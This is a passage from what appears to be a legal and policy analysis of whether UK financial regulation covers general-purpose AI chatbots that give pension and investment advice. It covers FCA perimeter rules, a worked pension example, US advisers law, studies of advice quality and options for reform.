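The Consumer Duty prohibits more harm than any of the American rules in the earlier cases, because honest disclosure does not excuse a foreseeably bad outcome. It does not specify what a customer's outcome should be compared with, as the savings agent example shows. A senior manager is in breach only if she failed to take reasonable steps, so a firm can be liable for what its model did even if none of its executives are.

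The British approach depends heavily on the firm for proof. The FCA can demand the data that the Duty obliges a firm to collect, which gives it more evidence than the SEC had at Betterment, where customers' questions exposed the coding errors. If the firm measured the wrong thing, the FCA may have no relevant data to demand. To act against a manager, the FCA must also establish what a reasonable manager would have done, and it has so far published examples instead of a standard.

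Personal liability could make sanctions more effective, because a company can treat a fine as a cost of business. Mills thinks it could restrain firms in a race to deploy AI, since an executive can't pass a ban or a damaged career on to shareholders. The record is less impressive. Abarca's fine of £81,620 was less than 0.2% of what TSB paid, and it came five years after the failure.

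## General-purpose chatbots that give financial advice

The Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime bind only firms that the FCA authorises. Many people now ask general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about money, but the developers do not run these chatbots as authorised financial services. In its March 2026 perimeter report, which sets out what it does and doesn't regulate, the FCA took the view that these users are not receiving regulated advice. If the advice is bad, they cannot go to the Financial Ombudsman Service or to the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which compensates customers when an authorised firm fails.

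The FCA considers that a chatbot a company sets up specifically to give financial advice, unlike a general-purpose one, probably falls inside its regulatory perimeter. Two apps could therefore run the same model and give a customer the same recommendation, but only one app's provider would owe her a duty.

### Who asks, and what they believe

Estimates of how many people use AI for help with their finances depend heavily on the question asked. Yonder's *AI Consumer Research*, a survey of 5,026 bank customers that the FCA commissioned for the Mills Review, found in April 2026 that 16% of people who manage their own finances were using AI for at least one task. ITPro's *FCA recommends expanded powers to boost financial services AI regulation* cites an earlier index in which 56% of adults had used AI for financial advice over the previous year. mallowstreet's *AI used by third of recent pension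 and investment consumers* puts the figure at 29% among people who had recently shopped for pensions and investments.

Mills reports that about 26% of consumers trust general-purpose tools for financial advice. That figure comes from a Yonder question about how reliable people thought the tools were, so it measures opinion more than dependence. Another 36% called the tools unreliable. Of those who used AI when choosing investments, 78% compared its answer with other sources and 18% said they followed its suggestion.

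More worryingly, only 40% of the people Yonder surveyed knew that they had no formal route to redress if a chatbot's investment advice went wrong. Of all respondents, 21% selected at least one protection that does not exist, but the figure was 41% among those who already used AI for their finances and so were most exposed to bad advice. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* similarly found in July that 44% of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them thought AI-generated financial information was regulated.

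### One conversation about a pension

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 makes it an offence to carry on a regulated activity in the UK without authorisation or an exemption. An activity is regulated if it is of a kind specified by the Treasury, concerns a specified type of investment, and is done by way of business.

Suppose a 57-year-old office manager has £90,000 in her employer's pension scheme, which charges 0.9% a year. She asks a chatbot about it.

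| What the chatbot does | Likely position in UK law |
|---|---|
| Explains how pension charges work | Information, which needs no authorisation |
| Says that index funds usually cost less than funds like hers | Generic advice about a type of investment, which needs no authorisation |
| Learns her age and savings, and recommends a named personal pension | Advice on a particular investment, a specified activity |
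| Shows a link to the provider, which pays for referrals | Possibly arranging a deal, and possibly a financial promotion |
| Fills in the forms and starts the transfer | Probably arranging a deal, a specified activity |

Guidance gives a customer facts or narrows her options, while advice deals with the merits of a particular investment. The definition of regulated advice is wider for an unauthorised AI company than for a bank. Since 2018, most authorised firms have given regulated advice only when they make a personal recommendation, which is one they present as suitable for the customer or base on her circumstances. For an unauthorised company, any advice to an investor on the merits of buying a particular investment can count as regulated advice.

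Since April 2026, authorised firms have also been able to offer targeted support, suggestions designed for a group of customers who share certain characteristics. With the right permission, her pension provider could suggest a product for people of her age who have not touched their savings. It could not use targeted support to tailor the suggestion to her alone, as the chatbot does in the third row.

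The AI company's best defence is the "by way of business" test. For advising and arranging, the test is whether the company carries on the business of engaging in such activities. Under the FCA's guidance, the answer depends on how continuous and commercial the activity is, its scale, and its share of everything the company does. These factors conflict here. If 1% of a chatbot's 100 million monthly conversations in Britain recommended particular investments, advice would be a tiny part of the business, but the company would be giving it a million times a month. An overseas company that only answers unsolicited questions may also qualify for an exclusion.

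That defence is weaker against the rules on financial promotions. Nobody may communicate an invitation or inducement to invest "in the course of business" unless an authorised firm has approved it, and a commercial interest is generally enough to meet the business test. A recommendation with a paid link to the provider looks much more like an inducement than a neutral comparison of pensions, which is probably not one.

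In this example, the new pension charges 0.3%, which saves the woman £540 in the first year. But the chatbot also suggested paying her future contributions into it, without asking whether her employer contributed. Her employer pays £150 a month, but only into its own scheme, so she gives up £1,800 a year. An authorised adviser would have had to find out about the employer's contributions before recommending anything.

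UK law has a safeguard that applies whatever the chatbot's status. If her pension had promised a guaranteed income and been worth more than £30,000, the scheme would have had to check that she had taken advice from an authorised adviser before releasing the money. Her pension has no guarantee, so the transfer goes through without this check.

### Where the strain begins

Mills rated the regulatory perimeter and the advice boundary on the same five levels as the other regimes. The perimeter comes under strain at the second level, two levels before the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty, because a chatbot that compares and ranks products can influence a choice without carrying out a regulated activity. At the third level, Mills expects personalised recommendations that resemble regulated activity but may fall outside it. By the fifth, AI platforms may be people's main route into financial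 services, and the perimeter may no longer cover the firms that influence them most.

The advice boundary works for one more level, but becomes harder to apply when AI makes personalised recommendations. At the highest level, Mills sees possible regulatory arbitrage, where software could manage people's money outside the advice rules. Authorised firms already complain that the rules stop them from offering personal help that an unregulated chatbot can give.

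Mills recommended that the FCA review general-purpose models within three to six months, including how the "by way of business" and financial promotion tests apply to them. The FCA would then decide whether to change its guidance, ask the government to change the regulatory perimeter, or make no change. He had seen no technology company trying to make financial services a core business, but he warned that subscriptions, referral fees and paid placement could establish something equivalent to advice before oversight caught up.

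### The FCA's answer and the case against it

Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, responded in a speech on 19 October, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). Professional Adviser reported her saying that the FCA's answer was "not simply to expand our remit" but to clarify the existing boundary. She asked providers of general-purpose chatbots for clear and consistent disclaimers, and promised to work with industry and AI developers on a framework for agents' identity, authority and accountability. According to EconoTimes, the FCA set no deadline for the disclaimers or the framework.

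Disclaimers could correct the mistaken belief that a safety net exists, but they would not create one. They may also change behaviour less than the FCA hopes. In its July survey, 73% of respondents knew that AI can be inaccurate, yet 38% thought it fine to make an investment decision based on AI output alone.

The UK's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators, whose joint forum is the DRCF, became firmer as personal AI agents approached the market. On 30 October, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) set out how existing law applies to these agents. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the DRCF added what it expects of firms launching them and complained that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026). Loosemore's blog post, *Latest Agentic Score*, gives Meta's Muse as an example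 of such an agent.

The FCA published its own statement on agents a week later. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) describes it in the most detail. The FCA's main concern is agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. It warned that a company does not escape authorisation by calling itself a technology provider, and that the FCA would use its powers against unauthorised services if necessary. It listed activities that may need authorisation, including financial advice, financial promotions, credit broking and payment services. According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), a product that starts by presenting information may also come to need authorisation as its developer adds functions.

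The FCA's November statement, which told companies to assess what their agents actually do, is hard to reconcile with its position in March. Its case for leaving general-purpose chatbots outside the perimeter rests on what the tools are for, since they "aren't set up" to help with financial decisions. But the woman with the pension received the same recommendation whatever the chatbot was set up to do.

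Gareth Fatchett, a solicitor, had already criticised that reasoning in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026). He asked several widely available models for financial advice and argued that the FCA's conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny", though he acknowledged legal complications. The wording of the law supports him on the specified activity, which depends on the advice given and doesn't mention the tool's purpose. It supports him less on the business test, which the FCA could reasonably read either way until a court decides.

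*Adams v Options* (2021), a pension case, strengthens the argument. An unauthorised introducer in Spain persuaded a man to move his pension into a new scheme and invest in storage units. The Court of Appeal held that the introducer had both advised him and arranged the deal, so he could undo his contract with the authorised pension provider, even though the provider had given him no advice. If a chatbot company needed authorisation and lacked it, a provider that accepted its users' transfers might face the same claim. Providers therefore have a reason to find out who is sending them customers. In its November statement, the FCA also asks firms to consider what liabilities they take on by accepting payments instructed by an agent.

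### The American definition and its exclusion for publishers

American law starts from a wider definition. Under the Investment Advisers Act, an adviser is anyone who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others about securities, whether directly or through publications. SEC staff have long read "compensation" to include any economic benefit, so a monthly chatbot subscription could qualify. As in the UK, the company could argue that advising on securities is not its business. But SEC staff do not require advice to be a firm's main activity, and generally ask whether the firm gives specific advice on more than rare occasions.

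The Act excludes the publisher of any bona fide newspaper or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". The Supreme Court interpreted this exclusion in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe had lost his registration as an adviser after several convictions but kept publishing investment newsletters. The Court held that the exclusion protected him because the newsletters gave every subscriber the same disinterested commentary and his communications with subscribers remained "entirely impersonal".

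A chatbot that tells everybody what an index fund is resembles a newsletter, but one that learns a user's age, savings and debts and then names a fund for her is giving personal advice, and doing so on demand instead of publishing regularly. The exclusion therefore poorly fits the conversations that matter most. Three justices in *Lowe* would have protected the newsletters under the First Amendment instead, and an AI company would probably make a free speech argument as well. That argument also weakens as the advice becomes more personal.

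The UK has a similar exclusion for periodicals and regularly updated information services, which depends on the principal purpose of the service as a whole. The provider of a general-purpose chatbot might try to rely on it, since the chatbot's principal purpose is not investment advice, though the Treasury evidently had newspapers and news services in mind.

American regulators have not settled whether an AI tool might need to register, a question Daly's February 2026 speech, discussed earlier, left open. Mills notes that the platforms Robinhood and Public already let customers connect their own AI agents to trade, though an agent's developer may owe those customers no duty.

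### How good the advice is

Researchers have tested chatbots' investment advice more often than their advice on pensions. In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice* (2025), Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues asked 32 models for portfolios to suit 64 invented investors. The models generally took more risk for investors who wanted it, and the portfolios' past performance matched that of professionally managed benchmarks. Larger models did better. Many of the models also favoured investments from the investor's own country, as human investors do.

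Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann were more critical in *Biased Echoes* (2025). Across four studies, they found that models' suggestions increased portfolio risk, including by concentrating on particular countries and industries and chasing recent trends. Instructions meant to correct this only partly worked. The two results are compatible, since a portfolio can match a client's appetite for risk and still hold too many American technology shares.

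Chatbots also make factual errors. In 2025 the consumer group Which? put 40 questions about money, law, health, travel and consumer rights to six AI tools, which scored between 55% and 71%. One question asked how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings account. The allowance is £20,000, but ChatGPT and Copilot gave advice without correcting the figure. *The AI financial advice gap*, a marketing article by the consultancy Valtech, describes the tools as competent on general principles but unreliable on personal calculations. Developers have since released much more capable models, so the scores are weak evidence of today's error rates.

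Real customers often leave out the fact that matters, as the woman did with her employer's contributions, and better models may not fix this. These tests mostly miss the problem. Fieberg and colleagues, for example, gave each model a complete description of the investor. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), Takayanagi and colleagues had 64 people talk to chatbot advisers. The chatbots often drew out people's preferences as well as a human adviser did, but when they failed, they could steer people towards unsuitable investments. The participants could not tell good advice from bad, and they were more satisfied with an extroverted chatbot even though its advice was worse.

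The FCA's *Money Talks* (2025) reported two pilots that the regulator ran itself. One used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to simplify financial terms, and the other answered questions about cash savings. According to GRIP's *FCA research finds financial services consumers keen on AI support*, the pilots showed potential but also a need for human intervention and careful testing. Neither task required the chatbot to recommend a particular investment.

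### What to compare the chatbot with

Only about 9% of British adults take regulated financial advice in a year. Mills also cites £300 billion held in low-interest accounts. For most people, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is doing nothing or asking a relative, so a policy that made chatbots refuse all financial questions could leave those people worse off.

If 1,000 people with pensions like the office manager's ask the same question and the chatbot gets it right for 950 of them, those 950 save £540 each and the other 50 lose £1,260 each. The group gains £513,000 and loses £63,000. At these amounts, it would gain overall as long as the chatbot was wrong less than 30% of the time. But the 50 who lose money have no claim on anybody, although compensating them would cost only £63 per user. Redress matters even if the average user benefits, and it matters more for decisions that people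 cannot reverse, such as giving up a guaranteed income.

### Four ways to respond

Clearer guidance would be the quickest option, and the FCA can issue it without Parliament. The FCA could most usefully clarify how often, and for what reward, a general-purpose chatbot can recommend named investments before this counts as advising by way of business. Companies could then design their products accordingly. But guidance cannot give users access to the Ombudsman if the law leaves the company outside the regulatory perimeter.

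Moving the perimeter could bring financial advice from general-purpose chatbots under FCA regulation, but ministers decide whether to propose it. The FCA's chief executive and a Treasury minister discussed the perimeter report at their annual meeting on 30 April 2026, according to HM Treasury (2026). The report lists general-purpose chatbots among issues outside the perimeter, but not among those where the FCA wants the law to change. The government can also turn down an FCA request, as it did in 2025 when it decided not to legislate on investment consultants, whose regulation the FCA had first made a case for in 2018. A new boundary would need careful drafting, because a rule that covered every mention of a fund would also apply to answers to homework questions.

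Regulating model providers directly would reach the companies with the most control. Mills suggests strengthening the FCA's powers under the regime for critical third parties, which now covers only systemic risks, and under a separate regime for activities the Treasury designates. But a model's developer may not know what an app built on it recommends, and nobody supervises a copy that a user downloads and runs at home.

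Consumer law already applies to AI companies. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for unfair commercial practices, and Mills would give the FCA the same direct powers. These powers work well against a company that advertises its chatbot as a qualified adviser or hides paid placements, but much less well for an honest mistake about an employer's contributions. Mills cites the Law Commission's finding that consumer protection law is technology-neutral but its effectiveness can depend on context.

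The most proportionate approach would leave general information alone and require authorisation when a company regularly recommends named investments to individuals and either earns money from the sale or carries out the transaction. That would cover the last two rows of the table, where the company has a commercial interest or the user has least time to reconsider. The third row is harder because requiring full authorisation might prevent useful answers. A lighter duty to ask for essential facts and offer redress might serve people without an adviser better, but Parliament would have to create it.

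### The four tests

The ban on unauthorised business covers everyone, including AI companies, but it is unclear whether a general-purpose chatbot carries on a regulated activity by way of business. The duties that would protect the user, such as suitability and the Consumer Duty, apply only to authorised firms. The law covers this case less well than any discussed so far, and its coverage weakens when the advice becomes personal.

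Whether a company breaks the law therefore depends mainly on its status. An unauthorised company that was advising by way of business would be breaking the law even if its advice was excellent. If it was not advising by way of business, a careless recommendation would breach no conduct rule, and the user would have to rely on consumer law or a negligence claim.

Proving what a chatbot said should be easier than proving what a human adviser said, because the user usually has a transcript. A regulator can also put the same pension question to a chatbot a thousand times and count how often the chatbot asks about employer contributions, provided the regulator records the version, the settings and anything the chatbot has stored about the user. Harm across the market is harder to detect, because an unauthorised company has no duty to monitor how its users fare.

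Carrying on a regulated activity without authorisation can bring up to two years in prison, and *Adams v Options* shows that customers may be able to undo the resulting contracts. But the FCA has not yet announced a case against the provider of a general-purpose chatbot. As long as it treats such chatbots as outside its perimeter, these penalties apply mainly to agents that carry out transactions.
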